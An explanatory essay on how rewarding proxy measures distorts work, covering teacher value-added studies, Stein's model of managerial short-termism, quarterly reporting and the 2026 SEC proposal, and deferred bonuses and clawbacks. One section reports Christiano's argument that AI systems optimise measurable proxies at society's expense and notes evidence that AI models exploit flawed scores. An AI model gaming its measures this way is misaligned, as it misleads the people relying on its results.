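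The two studies also measured different outcomes. Carrell and West compared calculus results with grades in later courses, which are themselves proxies for what the students eventually did with their education. Since the schoolteachers' effects faded from test scores and then reappeared in earnings, later grades may be an unreliable guide to lifelong effects. Because Carrell and West's direct estimate is very uncertain, the two studies may also conflict less than their summaries suggest.

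Neither study shows what happens after an employer starts paying for scores. Chetty and colleagues studied a period when little depended on a teacher's value added, and they warn that using this measure to evaluate teachers could lead to teaching to the test or cheating. They propose repeating their analysis in a district that evaluates teachers this way. Both papers mention a scheme by the economists Barlevy and Neal, which ranks pupils against comparable pupils and uses all-new questions in each test, so that teachers gain nothing by coaching pupils on old questions.

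### When rewarding a proxy does harm

Distortion is not inevitable. Paying for a proxy is likely to make the outcome worse than a fixed wage would if all of these conditions hold:

- Workers can raise the proxy in ways that do little for the outcome.
- Those ways gain more points for the same effort than good work does.
- They take time from better work or do damage themselves. (If the worker would otherwise have been idle, extra visible work still adds something.)
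- The reward is stronger than the worker's other reasons to do a good job, such as professional pride or the hope of being hired again.
- Nobody notices and corrects the problem before it has done much harm.

An employer can prevent most of the harm by removing any one of these conditions. The city's engineers could list the easiest ways to get a high grade for a flood memo and ask what each would do for the city. If the list includes tuning the storm model to match five famous storms, they can test the model on storms they haven't disclosed. The last condition is hardest to remove when results take twenty years.

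### Christiano's argument about AI

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) argued that AI could create these conditions throughout society. Machine learning improves systems by trial and error against feedback, so he expects it to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make people safer, since officials can lower the number of reports by discouraging them. As AI systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, these institutions would increasingly pursue measurable goals at the expense of what those goals stand for. People would notice some failures and revise the measures, but the systems would also become better at satisfying the revised measures. Christiano calls the result a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which people gradually lose their influence over society's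 direction.

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky raised three objections. The first was that people usually notice when a new technique gives silly answers. In the 1950s, for example, the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a method for solving certain optimisation problems, used a computer to plan his diet. The resulting plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more attempts he settled for a sensible diet. Second, Grue_Slinky saw no particular evidence of the predicted trend at the end of the 2010s. Third, Grue_Slinky asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits of machine learning, such as its need for a lot of data or its difficulty working out causes.

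The last objection is somewhat weaker now, because AI systems have improved at many of the tasks critics listed at the time, and better systems don't automatically produce better measures of what people want. There is also more evidence that AI models exploit flawed scores, though it is far from showing that society is losing control of its direction. AI may still make hard goals easier to measure, for instance by checking the reasoning in a long memo more thoroughly than the city's engineers could.

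People's record of noticing mistakes is reassuring mainly when the mistakes show up quickly. Dantzig could reject the vinegar in his computed diet before drinking any. Facebook took up to two years to find that weaker quality filters reduced activity, and a city may not discover for decades that its flood plan is bad.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with such a poor measure would weaken the incentive. A city can do that by paying its adviser a flat fee. A company whose rivals use AI to maximise measured profit has less freedom to do so, because it may go out of business before the work that the measure misses becomes profitable.

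## Short-termism among company managers

Companies on the US stock market publish their earnings every three months, and investors use those figures to estimate what a company will earn over the coming decades. Economists have probably studied quarterly earnings more closely than any other proxy for a late outcome, and they still disagree about how much harm this proxy does.

Many economists once thought that concern for the share price could do very little to make managers short-sighted. If a manager cuts a good investment to improve this quarter's earnings, the company is worth less, and competent investors will pay less for its shares. Michael Jensen therefore argued in 1986 that managers would be short-sighted mainly when they cared too little about the share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed how caring about the share price can make managers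 short-sighted even when investors price shares correctly.

### A trap that fools nobody

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts slowly, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see the earnings, but nobody sees the two parts separately. Managers can also raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's without investors seeing it, for instance by spending less on looking after customers or by charging high prices that will drive some of them away.

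Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year if its manager never borrowed. Borrowing $b million this year costs $(1.1b + b²/60) million next year, so the first dollar costs $1.10 and each further dollar costs more. Investors want a 10% return. If earnings are $1 million higher than expected, investors raise their forecast for every later year by $200,000, which adds $2 million to the value of the shares. The manager will sell a tenth of their own shares this year.

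An extra borrowed dollar gives shareholders a dollar now, because Stein's company pays out all its earnings, and it raises the price of the shares the manager is about to sell. The manager bears next year's cost only on the shares that remain. The manager therefore borrows until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + π × α/r)

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed, r is the return investors want, π is the fraction of shares the manager sells, and α is the weight investors put on current earnings. With r = 0.1, π = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.47. The manager gives up any hidden investment that returns less than 47%, although investors would be happy with 10%. In this example that means borrowing $11 million a year, at a cost of $14.1 million the year after.

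Investors can do this calculation too. They expect the borrowing, and they correct for it.

| Situation | Reported earnings ($m) | Investors' estimate of earnings without borrowing ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect no borrowing, and there is none | 100 | 100 |
| Investors expect no borrowing, and the manager borrows | 111 | 111 |
| Investors expect borrowing, and the manager borrows | 96.9 | 100 |
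| Investors expect borrowing, and the manager stops | 85.9 | 89 |

Everyone would prefer the top row to the third, where the company loses $3.1 million a year without deceiving anyone. But a manager whom investors trust gains by borrowing secretly, so the trust can't last. Once investors expect borrowing, a manager who stops looks like the manager of a company in trouble, and the shares lose $22 million in value. If the manager owns 1% of the company, stopping costs him or her $132,000 this year, including the smaller dividend, and brings in only about $115,500 next year, discounted to today's value. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

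The city's engineers could have the same problem with their advisers. If they assume that every adviser polishes the memo to get higher marks, they will discount the polish, and an adviser who spends the time checking the soil instead will hand in a memo that looks worse than it is.

The trap is tighter when current earnings are a better guide to the future. Let k be the variance of the lasting changes in earnings divided by the variance of the temporary ones. Investors then put on current earnings a weight of

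α = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

In the example, k is 0.05 and α is 0.2. If k were 0.5, α would be 0.5 and the manager would pass up hidden investments returning less than 83%. Stein uses this relationship to explain why young biotechnology companies can lose money for years and still have high share prices. Investors can learn almost nothing about a drug still in development from a company's current earnings, so they hardly react to those earnings. The high share prices of such companies therefore don't prove that the stock market leaves mature companies free to invest.

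Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which Jensen took as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein's model weakens this evidence because its short-sighted managers accept only exceptionally good projects. Investors should be more pleased to hear of a project if they know it had to clear a 47% hurdle rather than a 10% one.

Stein expected managers to cut spending that investors can't easily see, and to leave factories and equipment mostly alone. The theory is hard to test because company accounts contain the least information about the cuts it predicts. He offers one suggestive case. In 1980 the chip maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to finance small technology companies. Their losses did not appear in Analog's earnings until an accounting change in 1985. The subsidiary's yearly investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in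 1986, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing. But the investments may have fallen because the small companies had disappointed Analog.

### What finance executives admit

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 401 companies. They asked what a company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% of the executives said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value, but only 8% said they would change accounting assumptions. Asked separately, 78% said they would give up some value for smoother earnings.

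Their reasons are close to Stein's. Several executives told the researchers that every company adjusts its spending to produce steady earnings. Investors therefore assume that a healthy company can always find another cent or two per share, and they read a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One executive compared it to seeing a cockroach and assuming that there are hundreds more behind the walls. Executives also feared for their careers, and more than three quarters said that concern for their own reputation helped explain why they wanted to hit targets.

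The 80% figure may overstate short-termism, since some of the spending may be wasteful and a company can often make up a month's delayed advertising. The 55% figure is better evidence because the question mentioned a loss of value, though only a small one. Only 10.4% of the executives approached replied, and they described what they might do rather than what they had done. But few executives have a reason to make up such an admission. The survey took place soon after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, when even a legitimate accounting adjustment could attract a regulator's attention, so respondents may have been more willing than executives normally are to cut or delay spending instead of adjusting the accounts.

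In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), the same researchers claimed that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of that period did. They based this on a survey of intentions, which can't easily support such a comparison.

In the survey, executives at privately owned companies, which have no public share price to protect, were at least as willing to make these sacrifices: 59% would delay a valuable project, and 86% would cut discretionary spending. The survey included only about 45 such companies, so the small differences from listed companies mean little. But the private companies evidently had targets of their own, and their executives were much more likely to mention promises to lenders. Pressure for good short-term figures can therefore come from owners and banks as well as from the stock market.

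### Private companies and vesting shares

Companies' actual behavior is better evidence than executives' statements about what they would do. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested considerably less and responded less when investment opportunities improved. The gap was larger in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, as Stein's formula predicts for a higher α.

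The stock market may not have caused this difference. Companies choose whether to list their shares, and those that do may be at a stage when they need less new investment, even if they match a private company in size and industry. Asker and colleagues could control only for differences they could observe, and a company's accounts don't show its plans or its owners' ambitions.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) avoided much of this problem by looking at changes within companies. Boards often pay chief executives in shares that can't be sold until they *vest* on a set date. Many executives sell soon afterwards, so an approaching vesting date works like a rise in π, the fraction of shares that Stein's manager is about to sell. The board normally set the date several years earlier, when it could not have known what opportunities the company would have in the quarter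 when the shares vested.

The study found that companies cut the growth of their investment in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. They were also more likely to issue good news about future earnings. The timing is hard to explain unless some executives were thinking about the price at which they would sell. But it doesn't reveal how much the cuts cost shareholders, since postponing a project for one quarter does much less damage than cancelling it. (The finding is one reason for making executives wait longer for their shares.)

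### The case that the damage is small

The finance economist Steven Kaplan argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) that US corporate profits are evidence against decades of short-termism. Critics were already complaining about short-termism around 1980, and companies that had neglected good investments since then should have become less profitable, but profits have been high by historical standards. Investors have also paid high prices relative to current earnings, which would be strange if they ignored everything beyond the next quarter.

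Kaplan adds that if listed companies kept turning down good long-term projects, venture capital funds should be able to take them up and earn extraordinary returns year after year. The funds' returns have been good in some periods but mediocre in others.

In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018), the legal scholar Mark Roe looks at spending across the whole economy and finds that research and development had grown as a share of the US economy, rather than collapsing as critics feared. Spending on buildings and equipment had weakened, but it had also done so in other rich countries where the stock market has less influence over companies. Roe also points out that shareholders can invest the money a company pays them in a younger company, so a cut at one firm may finance growth at another.

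These arguments are strong evidence against the idea that a focus on quarterly earnings has ruined American business, but weaker evidence against a moderate loss. In the example above, every company passes up investments with returns of up to 47%, yet profits are only about 3% lower than they would otherwise be. A shortfall of that size would be undetectable in national profits, which also depend on taxes, interest rates, wages and competition. High share prices don't rule out such a loss either, because low interest rates also raise them.

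The spending figures have a similar limitation. Companies report research and development as a separate item, so investors can notice when a manager cuts it. Stein would expect managers to cut less visible spending, such as maintenance and customer service, which national statistics don't count as investment. Venture capital funds can't make up for these cuts, because they can't finance better customer service inside somebody else's company. Still, critics who claim large losses need to provide evidence of them, and a theory that places the damage where nobody measures it shouldn't be accepted too readily.

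Much of the disagreement is about how large the problem is. The vesting study is good evidence that some managers cut investment at particular moments to support the share price. But Kaplan and Roe are right that nobody has shown that shareholders as a whole lose a great deal as a result.

### Does measuring less often help?

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (Ramtohul, 2014) summarises the theory that frequent reports can discourage managers from starting bad projects but can also push them towards short-term results. The short-term pressure comes from judging a project before it has had time to pay off. A project that costs money for five years before it earns any appears as a cost in twenty quarterly reports, but only ten half-yearly ones.

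The best-known evidence comes from US companies that began to report more often between 1950 and 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compares the later change in each company's investment with the change at a similar company whose reporting stayed the same, which removes trends that affected both. Companies that the rules forced to report more often cut their yearly capital investment by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, according to Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia*. This is a large cut, since in one version of the comparison such companies had been investing 9.6% of their assets a year. Investment began to fall only once the reports became more frequent.

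In an early draft, *Real Effects of Frequent Financial Reporting* (2014), Kraft and colleagues tested in several ways whether the new reports had merely stopped managers from wasting money, and found evidence against it. Performance should have improved if the companies had cut waste, but if anything it declined. The cuts were also larger in industries where earnings are slow to reflect a company's prospects, and earnings in those industries are a poor tool for catching waste.

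Companies with spare cash, which have the most to waste, barely cut spending in most of the comparisons. Kraft and colleagues found that capital spending fell by 4.6% of assets at companies that paid no dividend and by a negligible 0.2% at those that did. This fits Stein's account, because a company short of cash may soon have to sell new shares and so needs a high share price. The pattern was less clear when they divided companies by size, because both large and small companies made cuts.

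The study is careful but has limits as a guide to current policy. More than 70% of companies already reported quarterly in this period, many of them by choice, so the companies that changed late were unusual. They cut investment in buildings and equipment, which investors can easily see and which Stein thought managers would be least likely to sacrifice. Either the pressure affects more kinds of investment than his model suggests, or something else also contributed to the cuts. The draft also cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which more frequent reporting reduced companies' cost of raising money by over 0.6 percentage points. Kraft and colleagues don't claim to know whether the harm outweighs such benefits.

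In 2007 Britain began requiring listed companies to publish updates between their half-yearly reports, and in 2014 it removed the requirement. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found no clear effect on investment either when the rule came in or when companies stopped publishing the updates. Rajgopal had also worked on the survey of finance executives, so he was unlikely to dismiss short-termism.

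The British rule required less than the American one. Companies could satisfy it with a description of their business instead of full accounts, so some managers had no new earnings figure to inflate. Most companies also kept publishing quarterly updates after the requirement ended in 2014. The British evidence is closer to present conditions than the American evidence, and it suggests that dropping a legal requirement will change investment very little if companies keep publishing the updates voluntarily.

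### The 2026 proposal for half-yearly reports

On 5 May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, proposed making quarterly reports optional. According to its page *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a company could file one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. It would still have to file an annual report. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a company would choose once a year by ticking a box, and could not change its choice until the following year. The new form would contain the same kinds of information as Form 10-Q, and companies would have the same 40 or 45 days to file it.

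US rules on how often companies must report have changed before. The SEC required quarterly sales figures from 1946 but dropped the requirement after companies opposed a 1952 plan to extend the reports to full income statements. It required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins gives short-termism as one reason for the proposal to let public companies report semiannually. According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes Rule Change to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026), he suggested that too much emphasis on quarterly results may encourage short-term decisions and discourage companies from going public. He also wants to reduce the work of reporting.

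Some accounting researchers support the plan for a different reason. In a *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they argue that no single frequency suits every company and that investors often learn little from quarterly filings. They cite a study by Li and Ramesh of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006. About 80% of the quarterly filings came after the company had announced its earnings, and share prices hardly moved in response to those filings. The researchers add that the filings still have value as a standard record that an accountant has reviewed.

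That evidence supports the claim that dropping the filing would do little harm. It also undermines the hope that dropping it would cure short-termism, because investors react to the figure in the earlier announcement, which companies could continue to make. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm commentary on the same Harvard forum, predicts that many half-yearly filers will do so at first, partly to keep investors interested and partly so that insiders can trade. Loan contracts and Nasdaq's rules may also require quarterly figures. In Europe, where the law requires only half-yearly reports, about half of public companies still report quarterly, according to the law firm Dorsey. A company that stops quarterly reporting while its rivals continue may face the cockroach problem again, as investors wonder what it has to hide.

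Opponents of less frequent reporting think it could make investors more short-sighted. In its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors expects share prices to become more volatile as investors spend their effort guessing how a company is doing. Stein's model gives the opponents some support. A six-month report averages out more temporary luck than a quarterly one, so investors would put more weight on each report, and halving the number of reports would not halve the pressure on managers.

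Most of the people who wrote to the SEC also opposed the plan, though published counts of them differ. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the accounting professor Tzachi Zach had counted 11,997 individual letters by 9 July, about 97% of them opposed. A separate SEC tally listed nearly 60,000 people who had sent form letters, all of them opposed, and the SEC was still posting comments at the end of July. People who write to a regulator aren't a representative sample, and campaigns can produce large numbers of form letters. When the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment professionals, surveyed 2,500 of them, a smaller majority, 62%, opposed replacing quarterly reports.

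In November, Wharton accounting professors Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert joined the critics. They concluded in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated its harms.

If the SEC lets companies choose, the results will be hard to interpret. Companies that switch will differ from those that don't, perhaps because they already have patient shareholders, so if they later invest more, that won't show that the switch was the cause. The rule was still a proposal on 23 November, when the law firm A&O Shearman reviewed the SEC's plans in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The firm expected the SEC to complete some significant rules in early 2027 but gave no date for this one.

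## Deferred pay and clawbacks

Stein's managers gain from hidden borrowing because they can sell shares before the cost appears. An employer can weaken that temptation through *deferral*, which means holding back pay for a set period so that the employer can reduce it if bad news arrives. A *clawback* takes back pay that the worker has already received.

Suppose a bank awards a loan officer a $100,000 bonus, pays half immediately and defers the rest for four years. If her loans go bad in the second year, the bank can cancel the deferred $50,000, a step British regulators call *malus*. It can also try to claw back the first $50,000, but she may have spent it.

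### The price of waiting

To a worker who discounts at 10% a year, $100 in five years is worth 100/1.1⁵, or $62, today. Employers usually have a lower discount rate. At 5%, the same promise costs the employer $78 today, so deferring pay is worthwhile only if what the employer learns in those five years is worth at least the $16 difference.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out how long the wait should be. In their model, a worker makes one hidden choice at the start, to do the job well or badly, and evidence about that choice arrives over time. If neither side minds risk, the employer should pay only after the sequence of events that points most strongly to good work. For a loan, that might be several years without a default. The informativeness of such a record at time t is

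I(t) = 1 − p_L/p_H

where p_L is the probability of the record after bad work and p_H is its probability after good work. I(t) is 0 if the record is equally likely either way and 1 if bad work could never produce it. It can't fall with time, because an employer can always ignore later evidence. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the best payment date is the one that maximises

e^(−Δr × t) × I(t)

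where Δr is the worker's discount rate minus the employer's. The employer should keep waiting as long as I(t) is growing by a larger percentage each year than Δr.

Suppose that checking a borrower properly costs the loan officer effort that she values at $10,000. A loan she has checked has a 95% chance of surviving each year, and an unchecked one has a 76% chance, so I(t) = 1 − 0.8^t. Skipping the checks reduces the expected value of her bonus by the fraction I(t). To make the checks worthwhile, the bonus must therefore be worth $10,000/I(t) to her today. With the discount rates above, the bank's costs are:

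| Years until payment | I(t) | Value to the officer today | Cost to the bank today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | $50,000 | $52,400 |
| 4 | 0.59 | $16,900 | $20,400 |
| 8 | 0.83 | $12,000 | $17,400 |
| 20 | 0.99 | $10,100 | $25,700 |

Paying the officer's bonus after about eight years costs the bank the least. After that, the bank learns little more about her work, while the extra it must pay her for waiting keeps growing. But if other banks' offers mean that her bonus must be worth $16,900 anyway, better evidence can't reduce that amount, and the bank should pay after four years.

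The same calculation gives a discouraging result for the flood adviser. Suppose a careful plan would survive the 200-year storm, a careless one would fail in it, and the two plans are otherwise indistinguishable. The chance that the storm has come within twenty years, which is I(t) here, is only 0.095. To make $10,000 worth of soil checks worthwhile for the adviser, the city would have to promise about $705,000 in 2046, at a cost of $266,000 today. Twenty years is close to the wait that minimizes this cost. The city could hire a second engineer to check the soil in 2026 for much less.

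Hoffmann and colleagues also conclude that if workers dislike risk, the employer should spread the payments over several dates and demand better performance for the same payment at later ones. In every version of their model, the employer has to know how likely each performance record is after good work and after bad work. A bank can estimate these probabilities from thousands of old loans, but a city can't estimate them from a single coastline.

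### Paying people to try something new

The timing of pay also affects which methods people choose. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. The employer sees only whether each period ends in success or failure.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. There is a 4 in 9 chance that the new method succeeds 90% of the time and a 5 in 9 chance that it never succeeds, so its first trial has a 40% chance of success. A worker who tries it, keeps it after a success and goes back to the known method after a failure can expect 1.06 successes over two periods, compared with 1.0 from the known method alone. But exploring raises the chance of failure in the first period from 50% to 60%.

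| Results | Known method throughout | New method tried first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 36% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 4% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure, then failure | 25% | 30% |

A bonus for early success would encourage the worker to stay with the known method, so in Manso's best contract for exploration, the employer pays nothing for an early success by itself. The employer pays for two successes in a row, which are the best sign in this model that the worker explored, and for a success after an early failure, so that the worker keeps trying. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

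The employer may even need to pay for early failure. Suppose the known method succeeds 80% of the time, and the new one has a 70% chance of working every time and a 30% chance of never working. A worker who tries the new method is then 1.5 times as likely to fail early as one who uses the known method, but only 1.09 times as likely to succeed twice. Early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration than two successes, and paying for it can be the cheaper way to make the known method less tempting. Because a worker could fail on purpose to collect the money, the contract must also pay enough for two successes to make deliberate failure unattractive.

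Deferred pay depends on the worker trusting the employer to keep its promise. After an early failure, the employer may be tempted to fire the worker or cut the pay, and a worker who expects this may never risk a new approach. Manso proves that no series of one-period contracts encourages exploration as cheaply as a long-term contract, and that in some cases they can't encourage it at all.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso tested the idea with a laboratory game about running a lemonade stand. Players explored more under a contract that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of players on that contract ended with the stand in the best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary pay for performance. The game avoided the main practical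 difficulty of deferred pay, because players did not have to wait years or wonder whether the experimenters would keep their word.

### Scientists with more time to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers approved the grant but advised him to drop the third project, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and in 2007 shared a Nobel prize for the work. He later wrote that if the evidence had come too late, his NIH funding would have ended.

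The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US research organisation, gives biologists more freedom to take such risks. It funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time, and usually renews the funding at least once. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their funding get two more years of tapering support. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

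In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared scientists under the two systems. According to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), they followed two groups until 2006: 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed from 1993 to 1995, and 393 others who had won prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Howard Hughes scientists before their appointment, and compared how each group's output changed afterwards.

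The comparison suggested that the Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that, adjusted for age, had fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. They used newer keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

Howard Hughes did not choose its scientists at random, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, so its selectors may simply have spotted people who were about to do their best work. The researchers could adjust only for what the records showed, such as past publications. They argue that the extra flops count against this explanation, because rising stars should have fewer failures. But anyone who publishes 39% more papers will probably have more flops too, and a 35% increase in flops means they were about as common per paper as before.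 The top papers are better evidence, since their share of the total rose by roughly 40%.

Even if the funding caused the improvement, patience may not have been the reason. Howard Hughes scientists also get expert feedback, freedom to change direction and a prestigious title that may attract citations and talented students. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a programme for a small elite would work as well for ordinary scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a study by Lerner and Wulf, in which companies whose research heads had more deferred pay produced more heavily cited patents. That fits the theory, but companies with ambitious research plans may also be more likely to defer pay.

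### Bankers' bonuses in Britain and the EU

Reckless lending typically produces profits first and losses later. Regulators therefore want bankers to be paid later, as Manso's explorers are, but they also want bankers to lose money when a failure comes to light.

Britain's banking regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), regard bonuses that encouraged excessive risks as one cause of the 2008 financial crisis. According to their consultation paper *CP16/24* (2024), the first UK rules required banks to defer part of a bonus for at least three years. A parliamentary commission later recommended deferring a substantial part of bankers' pay for up to ten years. In 2015 the PRA set a minimum of seven years for senior managers and three to five for other staff whose decisions could seriously affect a bank's risks. The EU has since raised its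 own minimum from three years to four.

In October 2025 the British regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone the rules cover, including senior managers. The final rules in the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) require banks to defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. A senior manager with a £1 million bonus now has to wait for £468,000 of it instead of £600,000. Banks can also start paying the deferred part after one year instead of three. If they pay it in equal yearly instalments, the average wait falls from five years to two and a half. To a manager who discounts at 10% a year, £100 of deferred pay is now worth about £79, up from £63, ignoring any interest. A&O Shearman notes that the new rules became compulsory on 1 January 2026 for banks that assess performance by calendar year, and that banks may also apply some of them to older unpaid awards.

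The regulators wanted to bring Britain closer to other countries and help its banks attract staff. They also had figures showing that, in recent years, 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. These figures support a four-year wait more than they support paying in instalments. After three years, a bank on the fastest permitted schedule has paid three quarters of the deferred money, while more than half of the bad outcomes are still hidden. The regulators reply that a bank can freeze payments during an investigation and cut a banker's other unpaid awards, including those for different years. That should work fairly well for people who stay at the bank and keep earning bonuses.

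It is less clear whether deferral has made bankers more careful. The regulators' reviews found that banks had adopted the rules and that the system was largely working as intended, but banks can comply without their staff taking fewer risks. Regulators also tightened many other rules after 2008, including those on how much capital banks must hold, so if risk-taking fell, it would be hard to tell whether deferral was the cause.

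PRA staff looked at cases in which a bank had cancelled some employees' deferred pay after something went wrong. In 80% of them, no senior manager lost anything. The regulators have now told banks to consider cutting pay further up the management chain.

Deferral may also drive pay into salaries, which banks can neither defer nor claw back. Suppose a bank discounts at 5% and a manager at 10%. Under the old seven-year schedule, £100 of deferred bonus cost the bank about £79 and was worth £63 to the manager. If the bonus had no effect on the manager's behaviour, both would have preferred an extra £70 of salary. The EU's cap on bonuses, which Britain abolished in 2023, also pushed pay into salaries. The PRA and the FCA think their reforms could encourage banks to pay a larger share in bonuses. If that happens, more of a banker's pay will be at risk, but for a shorter time. Most banks won't set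 their first bonuses under the compulsory rules until early 2027, so it is too soon to know whether it will.

### Clawbacks in the United States

The main US clawback rule for listed companies, SEC Rule 10D-1, covers pay based on incorrect accounts. Congress ordered it in the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis, and the SEC adopted it in 2022 by three votes to two. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks*, a listed company that has to correct its accounts must recover whatever it overpaid its executives because of the error. The rule also applies to "little r" corrections, which are too small to require the company to reissue its old accounts.

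Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 2% of profit. The company reports a profit of $100 million, pays her $2 million, and later corrects the profit to $80 million. She should have received $1.6 million, so she owes $400,000. According to Mondaq's *SEC Revisits 2015 Dodd-Frank Clawback Proposal*, the Dodd-Frank clawback rule as first proposed reached back three years and covered current and former executives, whether or not anyone was at fault. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, applies only to chief executives and finance chiefs, and only after misconduct, but it covers their whole bonus for a twelve-month period, not just the excess.

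Rule 10D-1 corrects errors in a proxy but doesn't help when the proxy is accurate and still misleading. If a company earns its reported profit by neglecting customers, or by making loans that fail five years later, the accounts may need no correction, in which case the executives keep their bonuses.

The scandal at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, was one such case. In September 2016 regulators fined it $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The board cancelled about $41 million in shares that the chief executive, John Stumpf, had not yet received. In April 2017, after an investigation by its independent directors, the board clawed back about $28 million that the bank had paid Stumpf the year before. It also cancelled shares and options worth about $66 million held by Carrie Tolstedt,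 who had run the branches.

Wells Fargo did not have to correct its accounts, so a rule like 10D-1 would have recovered nothing. The board could act because the bank had its own policies and still held much of the money. But some managers had known for more than ten years that employees were gaming the sales targets, and the board acted only after a public scandal. For most of those years, the sales figures had helped justify executives' bonuses.

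On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed removing the clawback check boxes from the front of companies' annual reports, along with some disclosures about how companies apply their clawback policies. Companies' duty to recover pay would not change (Akin, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure*, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul*, 2026). If the SEC adopts the plan, outsiders may find it harder to learn how often companies recover pay.

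### Luck, departures and long delays

Deferring pay exposes workers to luck as well as to the results of their own decisions. British banks must pay at least half of a bonus in shares or similar instruments, and a recession in the third year lowers the value of those shares however careful the banker was. An employer can correct for some of this by comparing its results with its rivals', but workers who dislike risk will still want higher pay. Deferral also creates a new date for people to plan around, as it did for the executives who cut investment growth when their shares were about to vest.

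A banker who resigns may also lose her deferred pay, but a rival that hires her can replace it. She then escapes the consequences of her old decisions unless her new employer agrees to cut the replacement award if those decisions turn out badly. Clawing back money from someone who has left can require a lawsuit, and directors may avoid one that would publicise their own poor supervision. Even a successful clawback recovers at most what the person earned, which may be tiny compared with the damage.

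Few of these arrangements work over twenty years. To someone who discounts at 10% a year, $100 in 2046 is worth $15 today, before allowing for the chance of dying first. A flood adviser who is 55 in 2026 may have retired long before the storm comes, and the adviser's firm may have closed. The city could hold back part of the fee until 2031 and reduce it if the gate costs far more than the memo predicted, or if inspectors find that the soil can't support the levees. That would give the adviser a good reason to check the cost estimate and the soil. To get a plan that also holds up in the storm, the city would have to rely on the adviser's conscience, or on somebody willing to reward good plans long after the work is done.

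## Prizes and funding paid after the fact

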